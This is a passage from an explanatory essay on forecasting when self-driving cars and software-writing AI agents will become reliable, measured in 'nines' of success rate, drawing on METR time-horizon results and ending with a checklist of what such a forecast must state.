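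The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo's cars drive in selected places and Perrone's longest timelines are for driving everywhere. He expects restricted services much sooner, and he notes that *β* can rise as a developer learns to fix faults faster. But the model's answer changes 10,000-fold between two plausible starting values, so it can't produce a date until somebody fits it to real failures.

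### Whether software agents face the same problem

People often compare self-driving cars with AI agents that write software. METR, a research organisation that tests such agents, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. This length, called the model's *time horizon*, is the time a skilled person would take to do the task. In METR's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and 80% of those that take about 15 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks at both success rates.

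Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds only 0.4 of a nine, yet it cut the task length to a quarter. Both rates are far below what driving needs. An 80% success rate is 0.7 of a nine, while human drivers have 4.8 nines per hour for injury crashes and 6.5 for deaths. If an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour were equally likely to fail at every moment, it would reach 99.9% only on tasks of about five seconds. A test with a few hundred tasks couldn't confirm this rough extrapolation, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would usually complete them all.

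Karpathy thinks software has the same problem as driving. He told Patel that any mistake in production-grade code can create a security hole that could expose the personal data of millions of people. On this view, agents will also have to become more reliable one nine at a time (from 99% to 99.9%, and so on) before anyone can let them work on important code unsupervised.

Christiano disagrees, arguing that most minutes of driving are easy and that the job is mainly to avoid mistakes in the rare moments that matter. He says software engineers can think carefully and test their code before anyone uses it, whereas drivers make a long series of snap judgements that they can't check. His argument is convincing for code that somebody reviews before it runs, but weaker for an agent that can change a live system directly, because the agent's mistakes take effect at once, as a driver's do.

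### What a forecast has to state

Anyone who predicts when compute will make self-driving cars reliable enough should state:

- what counts as a failure, per mile or per hour, and whether crashes caused by other people are included;
- the target and the present failure rate, counted in the same way, with an interval for the present rate;
- the roads, speeds and weather in which the cars will drive, and whether these will change before the date;
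- the exponent, the experiment it comes from, and how far beyond that experiment the forecast extends it;
- the assumed floor, and the reason for thinking it isn't higher;
- how fast compute, training data and onboard computers will grow;
- how many nines on the road the forecaster expects from each nine in simulation;
- a range of dates with a probability, and separately the chance that the developer never reaches the target;
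- a result that would change the forecaster's mind. With an exponent of 0.25, for example, the next tenfold increase in compute should cut simulated collisions by about 44%.
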